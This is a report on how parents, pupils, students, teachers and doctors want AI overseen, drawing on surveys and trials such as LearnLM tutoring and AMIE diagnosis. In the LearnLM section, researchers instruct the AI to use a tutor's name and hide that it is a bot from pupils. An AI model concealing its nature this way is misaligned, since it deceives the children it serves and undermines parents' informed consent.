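An adult patient usually consents to treatment and bears its consequences. In a school, different people have these roles. A pupil chats with the AI tutor, a teacher is responsible for what the class learns, and a parent consents on behalf of a young child. The parent isn't in the room and may not know about the chats. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that advises families on media, reports that children use AI more than their parents realise, especially for school.

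Students, parents and teachers can react differently to the same monitoring. If a teacher reads a pupil's chats with an AI every evening, the parent may feel reassured, but the pupil may feel watched and the teacher has more work. University students' position is simpler because they consent for themselves. They are also often the only people who check what the AI tells them.

Researchers have mostly studied university students. *Would You Want an AI Tutor?* (Fuligni, Dominguez Figaredo and Stoyanovich, 2025) reviewed 38 studies of what people think of chatbots in education. Students took part in 31 of them, 27 of which were about university students. Teachers took part in 12 and parents in none. Government research and opinion polls are more useful sources on the views of parents and schoolchildren.

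### Workshops in England

The most detailed study of parents and pupils is *Research on public attitudes towards the use of AI in education* (2024). The UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) commissioned it with the Department for Education, partly to find out how much human oversight people wanted. The research company Thinks Insight & Strategy met 72 parents and 36 pupils aged 11 to 18 in February and March 2024. The pupils and half the parents attended six-hour workshops in Birmingham, Bristol and Newcastle. The other parents, whose children were younger or had special educational needs, joined two online sessions of two hours each.

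Before giving their final views, participants saw demonstrations of educational AI tools and watched videos in which officials and education specialists explained the benefits and risks. After discussing these, each group set out the conditions under which it would accept AI. The five conditions were human oversight, permission from parents and pupils, common standards and regulation, limits by age and subject, and a share of technology companies' profits for schools.

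Participants wanted people involved at every step. They expected teachers to review any materials, marks and feedback that an AI produced. This resembles prior approval, although DSIT does not specify whether the teacher must review a mark before the pupil sees it. Participants knew that AI makes mistakes, and they assumed these would be harder to correct than a teacher's mistakes, which a parent or pupil can often raise in conversation. They considered unsupervised tools risky "at least to begin with", so they may accept lighter supervision later.

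DSIT's "human oversight" includes checking the AI, supervising pupils while they use it, and making sure that it does not displace teachers. A school that checked every AI-written worksheet could still disappoint these parents if it used the time saved to employ fewer teachers. Part of what people want from oversight is human contact, as when they want a clinician present during a medical visit.

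At the start of the sessions, most participants were sceptical, partly because they pictured pupils working directly with machines that had replaced their teachers. They became more comfortable when they considered teachers using AI to plan lessons or give feedback. But after hearing how AI systems learn from data, more participants questioned the quality of that data and whether enough people would check the output. They were especially concerned about unsupervised use after hearing about bias. Explaining AI to parents may therefore make them more willing to accept it but also lead them to expect more supervision.

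The organisers chose which videos to show, and 108 people cannot represent all parents and pupils in England. At the time, only a handful of the participants had deliberately used chatbots or similar tools. Many young people have since become familiar with chatbots, and about two-thirds of American teenagers used them in 2025, according to Bellwether's *Agency in the Algorithm* (2026).

Parents and pupils disagreed most clearly about age. Parents generally thought schools needed their permission if a child was under 16. Some pupils were happy for their parents to have a say but wanted the final decision about their own work and data from age 13 or 16. Pupils were also more likely to say that children could use AI directly from age 11 or 13, while many parents thought children could not meaningfully agree to it before 16.

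Pupils wanted more freedom from their parents, but they also wanted someone to oversee the AI rather than be left alone with it. They worried that nobody would notice its errors, that they would learn the wrong thing, and that they would then take the blame for mistakes it had taught them.

### What American parents ask for

The National Parents Union, an American advocacy group, regularly commissions polls of public school parents. For its *February 2026 Survey Topline* (2026), the polling company Echelon Insights surveyed 1,511 of these parents online. Echelon recruited them from online panels to fill quotas by gender, age, ethnicity and education, so they were not a random sample. It then weighted the answers to match the national population of public school parents.

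The survey asked whether each of four safeguards for AI chatbots "should or should not be required by law". The National Parents Union's *May 2026 Survey Topline* (2026) repeated the question with 1,527 parents and added an item about seeing a child's conversations.

| Proposed legal requirement | In favour, February | In favour, May–June | Who or what it controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warn minors before showing sensitive content | 86% | 89% | The AI's output |
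| Alert parents if a child discusses harmful or illegal behaviour | 85% | 90% | The child, through monitoring |
| Let parents limit the topics a chatbot can discuss | 84% | 84% | The AI, through advance limits |
| Require a parent's permission before a minor uses the chatbot | 79% | 81% | The child's access |
| Let parents see a child's conversations | Not asked | 83% | The child, and possibly the AI |

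Support for alerts rose by five points, but this may not reflect a change of opinion. In February, parents saw the items together in a grid, while in May and June each item had its own page.

Most of these measures would have parents do the monitoring. A parent reading a conversation might notice that the chatbot explained fractions wrongly, but would probably be more interested in what the child wrote. Neither survey asked whether a teacher or anyone else should check the chatbot's answers.

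The question also covered much more than school software. Vilcarino (2026) reported the February answers in an article about schools, *How Do Parents Want Schools to Handle AI?*, but the survey had just told parents to think about AI in general. A parent might have been thinking of Character.AI, an app for chatting with fictional characters, rather than a tutor chosen by a school. Parents may want less control over a school's tutor because they trust the school, or more because their child has to use it.

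In the February survey, 79% of parents wanted to be involved in decisions about AI tools at their child's school, though about half of these said they needed more information first. Only 16% preferred to leave such decisions to the school. Yet 57% said their child's school had not asked parents for their views on AI that school year. In the later survey, 88% thought schools should tell parents if their child will use AI, and 84% thought schools should disclose how staff use it, for example in grading. Parents who help choose a tool and its rules can help set limits in advance without reading every chat.

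The research firm Count on Mothers surveyed 2,290 American mothers in October and November 2025 about how their children used AI, what worried them and which safety standards or policies mattered most to them. Klein (2026) reports in *Moms Across the Political Spectrum Urge Caution on AI in Schools* that about a third were open to schools using AI if proper oversight and safety standards were in place. A fifth said schools should limit children's exposure to AI, 19% feared that AI companies put profit before children's safety, and 6% saw AI as a positive force that children should learn to use.

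The share of mothers who want oversight may be more than a third, since those who want to limit children's exposure may want it too. "Proper oversight" could mean supervision by a teacher, a parent or a government agency. About two-thirds of the mothers named unsafe or inappropriate content as a top concern, and a filter might block some of it without anyone reading a child's chats.

In its *AI In Education Task Force Meeting Remarks*, Moms for Liberty, a conservative campaign group for parents' rights, leaves decisions about teaching to qualified educators. It also opposes any AI that tracks, profiles or scores pupils in ways that affect their opportunities "outside the oversight of their parents". An AI that places pupils in ability groups would fall under both rules, because grouping is a teaching decision based on scores. The remarks give the group's own position and do not show how many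 parents share it.

*Talking Technology Tutors* (Otermans, Baines and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 111 parents and 109 teachers about conversational AI. Most in both groups were comfortable with children using it and thought it could support their development. They were also moderately concerned about privacy, plagiarism and the loss of human contact, which suggests that people can welcome an AI tutor and still want limits on it.

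### Students who supervise their own AI

University students usually decide for themselves how much of a task to hand over to AI. *Auditing Student-AI Collaboration* (Dan, 2026) surveyed students on an online master's course in computer science at the Georgia Institute of Technology. Dan kept only the 44 of 57 respondents who used AI at least occasionally for coursework, so the results leave out students who avoid AI, some of whom may want less of it.

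The students rated 12 academic tasks, such as summarising an article, correcting grammar, debugging code and solving a quantitative problem step by step. For each task, they chose how much an AI should ideally do to support learning:

| Rating | What the AI should do | How students described their current use |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | No use of AI |
| 2 | Give minor suggestions | Minor or partial help |
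| 3 | Share responsibility with the person | Moderate use |
| 4 | Handle most of the task with human oversight | AI handles most of the task, with oversight |
| 5 | Perform the task autonomously | Complete reliance on AI |

For each task, Dan compared students' average rating of how much automation they wanted with their average rating of how much they used. On most tasks, they wanted more than they used. The tasks they most wanted to automate included correcting grammar, formatting citations and giving feedback on drafts. The gap was small for debugging code and larger for quantitative problems. Dan argues that this is because students can test whether code works, whereas an error in a chain of reasoning is harder to spot. Some of the largest gaps were for study plans, flashcards and recommendations of things to read or watch, where students were interested in AI but used it relatively little.

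If Dan is right, students delegate more readily when they can check the result. The gaps are hard to interpret, though, because the two scales do not match exactly. A student who wants to share responsibility for revising essays but seldom writes one might choose 3 for the ideal and 2 for current use without wanting more automation. An average of 3 could also mean that everyone wants to share the task or that half want no AI and half want full autonomy.

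Inaccurate information was the most common concern, so a second survey asked how AI systems should address it. Dan received 53 valid answers. Students most often wanted sources they could check, and many wanted the AI to indicate when it was uncertain. Some wanted to see its reasoning or to flag errors. Most of these requests would help students check the information themselves, whereas the parents and pupils in England mainly expected teachers to check it.

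Students may not be able to check everything they would like to, and even a student who reads every answer may provide little oversight. Hasan and Mostafa (2026), in *Perceptions and Utilization of GenAI Tools among Data Science Students and Faculty*, surveyed 119 students at North Carolina A&T State University in 2024–25. More than 70% recognised the limitations of AI, including the need for experts to validate its output, but only 41% felt confident explaining an AI-generated analysis to someone else. In one study reviewed by Fuligni and colleagues, almost half of the students agreed with all of ChatGPT's answers, right or wrong, even though they had the answer key and had been warned about mistakes.

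### Thirteen university teachers

Hasan and Mostafa also surveyed 14 university teachers of statistics and data science, nearly all such staff at their college. They asked how important it was "to maintain human oversight" when teachers use AI to assess students or give them feedback. Of those who answered, 76.9% chose "very important", 23.1% chose "important", and nobody chose "neutral" or "not important". These percentages correspond to ten and three people, so probably 13 of the 14 teachers answered.

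Unanimity among 13 colleagues is weak evidence of what teachers elsewhere think, particularly in schools. The question also did not define oversight, so one teacher might have pictured checking every mark and another checking a sample after the marks had gone out. Only two of the 14 used automated grading systems in their teaching, so most were not drawing on experience of overseeing one.

Another question asked the teachers to choose a single main ethical concern. Of the 13, 11 (about 85%) chose over-reliance on AI leading to less human oversight, two chose biased evaluations, and none chose students' privacy. This suggests that oversight mattered more to them than bias or privacy, although teachers could have chosen the most popular option because they were concerned about over-reliance rather than oversight.

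### How expectations vary by task

Participants in England judged AI partly by how much a mistake would harm the pupil. DSIT sorted the uses discussed by how acceptable participants found them.

| Use of AI | Participants' view | Supervision they expected |
|---|---|---|
| Writing lesson plans, class materials and class tests | Acceptable | The teacher looks over what the AI produces |
| Giving feedback; marking classwork and class tests | Acceptable | The teacher reviews the feedback or marks |
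| Helping teachers decide what support a pupil needs | Unsure | A teacher monitors the tool and signs it off |
| Tutoring a pupil through a chatbot | Unsure | A teacher monitors the tool and signs it off |
| Marking exams | Unacceptable | Teachers or external markers assess any exam that AI marks |

Lesson preparation is the easiest use of AI to oversee because the teacher normally sees a worksheet before the pupils do and can throw away a bad one before it does any harm. American parents still want to know about it. In a survey question that listed lesson plans among its examples, 84% wanted schools to disclose how staff use AI.

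Participants in England would consider a tutoring chatbot that replies directly to pupils if a teacher monitored it and "signed off" on it, parents gave permission and the school protected pupils' data. The sign-off applied to the tool, so it could mean approving the chatbot once before pupils start using it, then relying on monitoring to catch later problems. Approving every reply would give parents more certainty, but a teacher with 30 pupils could hardly keep up. DSIT did not report which of these the participants had in mind. Parents of children with special educational needs were particularly hesitant about unsupervised AI tutors because they feared bias, insensitive replies and harmful content.

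Feedback is less risky if pupils can ignore it or ask about it. Dan's students wanted a high level of automation for comments on their drafts, which they could read and reject before handing in the work. Pupils cannot ignore a grade, however. Participants in England accepted AI marking for class tests but rejected it for exams, where a mistake could affect a child's future. They were also happier with AI marking science and maths, which they saw as having clearer answers, than English or art.

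There is little evidence on grading. The parents in England wanted a teacher to review AI marks, and the 13 university teachers wanted human oversight. The National Parents Union asked only about disclosure when it asked about grading. A parent who wants to know that AI marked an essay may also want a teacher to mark it again, or may only want to know whom to ask about the result.

Overseeing the AI is hardest to separate from monitoring its user when the AI is spotting distress. Bellwether reports that 10% to 18% of American teenagers use chatbots for emotional support or advice. Participating parents and pupils in England both expected a school's AI to raise a flag if a pupil sought harmful content or mentioned something that suggested a risk to the child's safety. They were therefore accepting some monitoring of pupils in return for protection.

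It is less clear who should receive the warning. In the American survey, 90% of parents wanted chatbots to alert parents to potentially harmful or illegal behaviour, which covers much more than distress. A pupil whose problem is at home might prefer the alert to go to a teacher or school counsellor. The National Parents Union found that 83% of parents supported letting parents see a child's chats, but it did not ask them whether teachers should see the chats too, and it did not survey the children.

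### How this evidence compares with medicine

The medical evidence is stronger mainly because some of it, such as the rash experiment by Bracic and colleagues, measures what people would give up for oversight. None of the education surveys above tested whether people would accept a worse tutor, slower feedback or a higher cost in exchange for a teacher's supervision, so they show that people want oversight but not how strongly.

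The polls of parents were reasonably large, but they did not include a question about whether parents would give up other uses of teachers' time to have AI monitored. The National Parents Union did present a trade-off on another subject in the same survey that covered chatbots. It told parents to imagine that their school district had to make one of eight cuts to balance its budget. About 31% chose a four-day school week, 6% chose fewer teachers with larger classes, and 23% said they could not choose. The union could have used a similar question to find out whether parents would rather have teachers spend an hour a week checking an AI tutor or teaching small groups.

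Most of the 38 studies that Fuligni and colleagues reviewed used interviews or questionnaires. Six were experiments, three of them randomised trials. They do not list conjoint experiments among the study types, though some on AI in schools may exist. Their search covered only the first 100 results on Google Scholar, so they could have missed relevant work.

The workshops in England came closest to presenting people with competing options. In the first workshop, the organisers asked participants to compare three imagined futures that differed in how schools used AI, what data it needed and what rules governed it. Participants found this so difficult that later groups described the future they wanted instead. These groups could combine whatever they liked, and they asked for AI to be optional and for every pupil to have equal access to it, but they said little about how a school could provide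 both. A study of schools could avoid this difficulty by describing each option in a few short features, as the rash experiment did, such as how well an AI tutor teaches, how quickly it replies and whether a teacher reads the chats.

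## Approving each output before it takes effect

Patients who want a doctor to have the final say on a diagnosis, and parents who want a teacher to review AI marks, are asking for something close to prior approval, in which a person accepts, edits or rejects the AI's draft before anything reaches the patient or pupil. The reviewer may catch a mistake before it does harm, but may also miss it or replace a good answer with a worse one.

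### When review reduces errors

Some simple arithmetic shows when approval makes outputs more accurate. Let *e* be the share of AI outputs that are wrong, *d* the chance that the reviewer catches and fixes a wrong output, and *f* the chance that the reviewer spoils a correct one. The errors that remain are those the reviewer missed plus those the reviewer added:

final error rate = *e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

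Review helps only if this is lower than *e*, the error rate without review. Rearranging gives the condition *e* > *f*/(*d* + *f*).

Suppose a dermatologist corrects 60% of the skin program's wrong classifications and wrongly changes 1% of the right ones. (These figures are invented to illustrate the formula.) The threshold is then 0.01/0.61, or about 1.6%. The table shows the results for 1,000 classifications.

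| AI's error rate | Errors before review | Errors she misses | Errors she adds | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 40 | 9 | 49 (4.9%) |
| 3% | 30 | 12 | about 10 | about 22 (2.2%) |
| 1% | 10 | 4 | about 10 | about 14 (1.4%) |

When the AI gets 10% of results wrong, a dermatologist's review halves the errors. When it gets 1% wrong, the same dermatologist working just as carefully makes the results worse, because only ten of every 1,000 results need correcting and she may wrongly change some of the other 990.

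She may also catch a smaller share of errors when they are rare, since someone who has just read 200 good results probably reads the next one less closely. If she catches 20% of errors instead of 60%, the threshold rises to 4.8%. Review would then raise a program's error rate from 3% to about 3.4%.

The formula gives all errors equal weight, although missing a melanoma is much worse than ordering an unnecessary biopsy. If fixing a wrong result prevents ten times as much harm as spoiling a correct one causes, the threshold falls from 1.6% to below 0.2%. A clinic could then have good reason to keep reviewing a very accurate program's outputs, provided its reviewers' mistakes are mostly overcautious.

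### Tutors who approve an AI's messages

Google's LearnLM Team and Eedi (2025), in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students*, tested prior approval in five UK secondary schools. Eedi, an online maths platform, offers pupils either a written hint or a chat with a human tutor when they get a question wrong. In May and June 2025, the researchers randomly assigned 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 to hints or chats. They then randomly assigned each chat to a tutor working alone or to one supervising LearnLM, a version of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash trained for teaching. LearnLM drafted the messages, and the tutor revised each one until they would be happy to send it as their own.

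The 17 tutors, all qualified teachers, approved 2,691 of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts (74.4%) unchanged. Some of their edits only removed an emoji, which suggests they were reading the messages. About 44% of the edits changed the pace, usually to let a pupil move on instead of answering another question. Another 34% made a message clearer or more accurate, and 20% changed its tone. One tutor liked to greet pupils she had helped before, which LearnLM couldn't do because it had no information about earlier chats.

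Tutors later reviewed the edited drafts and found five factual errors but nothing harmful. In one, LearnLM misquoted the answer a pupil had chosen. The LearnLM Team reports this as an error rate of 0.1%, but the tutors looked for errors only in edited drafts, so the count leaves out any error in a draft that a tutor approved unchanged. If the tutors caught 60% of the errors, LearnLM made about eight, of which about three reached pupils. If they caught only 10%, it made 50, of which 45 reached pupils.

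The pupils learned at least as much with LearnLM as with a tutor alone. The table shows the estimated share who answered correctly after each kind of help.

| Question answered correctly | Written hint | Tutor alone | Tutor supervising LearnLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same question, on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Any later question in the unit | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| The first question on the next topic | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

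The 5.5-point advantage on the next topic is uncertain, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to 12.4 points. More importantly for oversight, no pupils chatted with LearnLM unsupervised, so we can't tell from the trial how much the tutors' approval added. Some edits may have reduced learning. In one chat, LearnLM asked a pupil to explain why a correct answer was right, and the tutor replaced the question with the explanation. This may have spared an impatient pupil some frustration or taken away a chance to think the problem through.

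AI output is also easier to review in maths. Eedi gave LearnLM the correct answer to each question and an explanation of the pupil's likely misunderstanding. A maths teacher can also quickly spot a wrong highest common factor. The LearnLM Team warns that the trial gives limited evidence about subjects such as history and literature, where interpretation matters more. A teacher reviewing AI comments on an essay has no answer key and may have to read the whole essay to judge the comments.

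Approval also limits how many more pupils a tutor can help. After the trial, the LearnLM Team ran a simulation in which six tutors chatted with six others who played pupils. Tutors could manage 3.5 chats at once on average with LearnLM and 2.3 without it, but each chat took longer. The team estimated that a tutor could handle 41 chats an hour instead of 35, which would cut the cost of a chat from about £1.00 to £0.86. Less than half a penny of that is for the AI, and the rest is the tutor's wages. A typical chat had about eight turns, so a tutor handling 41 chats an hour would get a new draft roughly every 11 seconds, or every 22 seconds if half the turns were the pupil's.

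The pupils knew that tutors might use AI, but they couldn't tell when. The screen looked the same in both kinds of chat, and the researchers instructed LearnLM to use a tutor's name and not reveal that it was a bot. A parent who wants a person to approve an AI's messages may also want the child to know that an AI wrote them.

### Doctors who review an AI's diagnosis

*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett et al., 2025) tested a version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot, running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. AMIE interviews a patient by text but must not offer a diagnosis or personal medical advice during the interview. It then writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and next steps. A doctor reads both alongside the transcript, makes any changes, and either sends the message or asks for a follow-up consultation.

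Vedadi and colleagues call this "asynchronous oversight" because the doctor doesn't have to be there during the interview. The patient still receives no diagnosis until the doctor approves it. The interview follows limits set in advance, which a second program enforces by checking each of AMIE's replies for medical advice.

Actors playing patients went through each of 60 scenarios with AMIE, an AI system, with an early-career primary care doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Like AMIE, the clinicians had to leave the diagnosis to a reviewer. Twenty doctors with more experience then reviewed all the cases without knowing whether an AI or a person had conducted the interview.

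The reviewers sent AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Independent doctors then rated the diagnoses from before and after the edits. The reported percentages imply that the edits improved AMIE's diagnoses in four of the 60 scenarios, worsened them in 13 and left their quality unchanged in the other 43. Edits helped more often when a person had written the draft, improving 20% of the early-career doctors' cases and about 17% of those from nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

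This pattern fits the formula. AMIE's leading diagnosis was correct in 81.7% of scenarios by an automated rating, compared with 53.3% for the early-career doctors and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. AMIE's reviewers therefore had fewer mistakes to fix and more good work that their edits could make worse.

The reviewers may have done better than these ratings suggest. Many of their edits shortened AMIE's long notes, for example by removing its reasons for a diagnosis, and raters may have marked the notes down for that. Vedadi and colleagues also point out that reviewers and raters may have disagreed about a case or had different readers in mind. In interviews, reviewers complained that they had too few ways to contact the patient directly, whereas doctors in real clinics often can.

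Reviewers also consistently corrected details that AMIE had made up or got wrong, and they often added tests or more urgent care. In one case, AMIE missed the patient's pain in the upper right abdomen and so judged an inflamed gallbladder less likely. Despite the reviewers' corrections, the independent doctors rated the reviewer's decision favourably in only half of AMIE's cases, and they objected more often to the editing than to a lack of information.

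Review took about 60% as long as a full text consultation by a doctor in an earlier study. A clinic could therefore save doctors considerable time while still requiring their approval, although the reviewers found reading and editing the notes demanding.

The LearnLM and AMIE studies both come from the companies that built the systems, and Google has since released newer models. If newer models make fewer mistakes, reviewers will have fewer to fix, and it will matter more that they don't introduce new ones.

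### Why reviewers accept wrong answers

Researchers measure automation bias by deliberately giving people wrong advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews several such experiments with doctors. In the clearest one, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product, but which the researchers had actually chosen. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

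| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong | Correct overall on the last 40 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | about 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | about 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | about 71% |

Someone who accepted every suggestion without looking would have been right on 28 of the last 40 mammograms, or 70%. By this calculation, only the very experienced radiologists did better, and only slightly. The less experienced ones followed most of the wrong suggestions and also disagreed with about a fifth of the right ones.

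These figures probably exaggerate the problem in real clinics. As Sánchez notes, the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the ratings. Some of the incorrect ratings may also have been off by only one category. Still, even very experienced radiologists were much less accurate when the suggestion was wrong.

Reviewers can also overlook what an AI leaves out. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service (NHS) examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without the AI to 39% with it. This matters for approval because many of the outputs that doctors approve are negative results. When the AI misses a cancer, the doctor has no flagged spot to check, as there would be with a false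 alarm.

Training may not be enough to prevent automation bias. In one trial, 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI received advice from a large language model on six written cases. For about half of them, the researchers had put serious errors into the advice on three cases, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped.

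People may over-trust advice from any source, not just from machines. The same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI or to a human expert. A senior doctor who approves a junior colleague's plan could make the same mistake, so it isn't fair to judge human approval of AI outputs against a perfect reviewer.

Doctors can also fail to benefit from good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors worked through difficult written cases with or without access to GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. The median score was 76% with access and 74% without, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The doctors could consult GPT-4 as they wished, which differs from approving a finished draft. The researchers did not establish why access helped so little, but doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression.

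Sánchez suggests the difference lies in how easily a doctor can check the output. In a Swedish trial with more than 105,000 women, breast screening with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in standard screening, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%. A radiologist can check a mark on a mammogram by looking at that spot, whereas checking a diagnosis in a complicated case takes much the same reasoning as making one. Sánchez presents this as an untested hypothesis, but if it is right, teachers should also be better at approving AI answers to maths problems than AI feedback on essays.

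An approval rate alone doesn't show whether reviewers checked the outputs or rubber-stamped them. LearnLM's tutors may have approved three-quarters of its drafts because the drafts were good, because the tutors were busy, or both. Doctors have been more reluctant to use AI drafts of replies to patients. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of such drafts, published between 2023 and 2025. In the live pilots, which usually ran GPT-4, clinicians seldom used the drafts and almost always had to edit them before sending. Many felt that the drafts lightened their work, but measurements of time saved were inconsistent.

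Low use and frequent edits suggest that these clinicians were not approving drafts without checking them, but don't show whether they caught the errors that mattered. A clinic or school could test this by adding a few known errors to drafts, counting how many its reviewers catch, and removing the rest before release.

### Whether reviewers keep their skills

If relying on AI weakens reviewers' ability to judge a case without it, they will catch fewer errors over time, even if the approval procedure stays the same.

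The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, where AI marks possible polyps on live video and the doctor decides which marks to act on. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four centres in Poland that had begun to use such a system routinely. They compared colonoscopies performed without AI in the three months before its introduction with those performed without it in the three months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of 795 procedures before the introduction and 22.4% of 648 after.

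That is a fall of about a fifth, but something other than AI may have caused it. The study wasn't randomised, so the patients could have differed between the two periods. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI at Queen Mary University of London, urging caution about blaming AI alone. The data are also fairly old, running from September 2021 to March 2022 according to Reiss in *AI use in colonoscopies may erode doctors’ tumor detection skills, study finds*. They therefore concern an early image-recognition system, not a language model.

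A later Norwegian trial found no such loss (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*). The trial followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies between 2021 and 2025. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with the second software version of GI Genius, and then without it again. The trial measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

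| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had AI. After Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for differences such as the patients' age, neither group's results after AI differed significantly from those before it. The two studies may conflict less than they seem. For the experienced doctors, the confidence interval includes a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The Norwegian measure also excludes polyps smaller than 5 mm. In an earlier trial that Sánchez reviews, much of the benefit of AI came from finding adenomas of 5 mm or less, so doctors could have lost some skill at spotting small growths without affecting the Norwegian figures.

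People who learn with AI from the start may fare differently. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who trained with AI did better in their later colonoscopies than those who trained without it, although they studied only six doctors. Another study, by Okumura and colleagues, prompted a reassuring commentary titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*.

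Teachers might also learn from the AI they supervise. Three of the five tutors the LearnLM Team interviewed said they had picked up new ways to teach. One used to try to identify a pupil's misunderstanding herself, but now asked pupils how they had arrived at an answer. Another tutor, however, said she had begun to feel disappointed when a chat came without AI suggestions. The tutors had supervised LearnLM for only seven weeks and had also taught without it on the same days, which may have helped them stay in practice. A teacher who spends years approving AI marks and rarely marks an essay unaided would have less opportunity to practise.

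### What makes a reviewer responsible

Approval makes a named person answerable for the result, a benefit that error rates don't measure. People in the Singapore experiment cared a great deal about having such a person. In a school, a parent who thinks an AI has marked an essay unfairly can talk to the teacher who approved the mark.

Approving an output doesn't by itself put the reviewer in control. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight and argue that a person can do this only if they meet four conditions.

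The first is causal power, the ability to change what happens. A dermatologist lacks this power if the clinic releases the skin program's result after she rejects it. Sterz and colleagues call choices that have no effect "pseudo-options". AMIE's reviewers could edit or withhold a message but could not question the patient themselves, so their power was real but limited.

The second condition, epistemic access, requires the reviewer to know enough about the risk and how to avert it. The reviewer doesn't need perfect knowledge, but a teacher who sees an AI's mark without the essay knows too little. The reviewer may also need to know who will read the output. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* includes a study in which GPT-4 drafted replies to messages sent from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17. When a parent or other proxy had written the message,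 GPT-4 recognised this 76% of the time. It disclosed confidential information without being asked in fewer than 1% of cases, but a doctor who knows the family is better placed to notice when a reply would reveal a teenager's secret to a parent.

Self-control is the ability to choose an action and carry it out, which includes paying attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a job supervising self-driving vehicles that is so dull a normal person's mind wanders. Approving hundreds of nearly faultless drafts could have the same effect. The reviewer must also have fitting intentions, meaning they want to reduce the risk. A doctor who mainly wants to clear the queue before going home may have the power, knowledge and concentration to stop a bad result and still let it through.

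Better design can make some of these conditions easier to meet. Sterz and colleagues describe systems that produce a short list of answers with a chosen probability of including the right one. The system acts alone if the list has only one answer, and otherwise a person chooses from the list. For certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from such a list. A clinic that used this method would give up prior approval whenever the list had only one answer, and would depend on the system's confidence being justified.

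According to Sterz and colleagues, the first three conditions are together enough to make someone morally responsible, so effective oversight requires a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. A hospital therefore can't make a doctor morally responsible for an AI's mistake just by requiring her signature. If she had ten seconds for each case and no access to the patient's history, much of the responsibility lies with whoever arranged the work that way. Sterz and colleagues also cite critics with a related worry that human oversight can serve to legitimise a flawed system. For example, a doctor's signature may reassure a patient even if it did nothing to make the diagnosis safer.

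Sánchez explains that a doctor may still be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for ignoring available information after rejecting a correct one. Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article in which Sokol reports that NHS Resolution, which handles negligence claims against the health service in England, has received its first claims that name the use of AI as a possible factor.

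Sokol advises doctors to record why they accepted or rejected an AI's recommendation, and not to accept one just because the AI made it. Written reasons would protect careful doctors and make rubber-stamping harder to hide, but they would also make each approval take longer. A clinic that required them every time would lose some of the savings that led it to use AI.

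## Watching live and checking afterwards

When a reviewer must approve each answer before it is sent, every patient or pupil has to wait. They get a reply at once if the system answers first, but a supervisor who spots a mistake may be too late to stop it. How much harm the supervisor can still prevent depends mainly on how soon they notice the mistake and whether they can reach the person affected.

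### What a supervisor can still prevent

A teacher watching a dashboard of 30 pupils' chats with an AI tutor can hold back a wrong reply only if replies go out after a short delay. Otherwise, she has to walk over to the pupil and correct the mistake. Either way, she will miss most replies if each pupil gets one a minute, because a new one will appear every two seconds.

Live monitoring is more practical when a professional has only one conversation to follow. *Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a scoping review, describes ExpandXR, in which a therapist watches AI characters throughout an exposure exercise and can make the exercise milder or end it. In *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia*, a preliminary study, a facilitator attended the sessions and noted errors that forced patients to restart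 tasks. Such monitoring protects patients closely but occupies a staff member for the whole session.

Software can scan chats and flag those that a person should read, which lets fewer people cover more conversations. It can pause a flagged chat and call someone immediately, or add the chat to a list that staff open on Monday. The first arrangement would prevent much more harm.

Escalation hands the case to a person, who can help with what happens next but cannot take back what the system has already written. Reading a sample of logs usually happens even later and mostly protects future users, although staff can sometimes contact a person whose conversation they have read.

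| Form of oversight | What it can still prevent | What it can only correct next time |
|---|---|---|
| Live dashboard | A bad reply, if there is a delay and someone is looking at that chat | Bad replies that went out while the supervisor was looking at another chat |
| Automatic flag | Further harm in the flagged conversation, if someone reads the flag in time | Faults that the software failed to flag and someone found later |
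| Escalation to a person | Harm after the handover | Bad replies before the handover |
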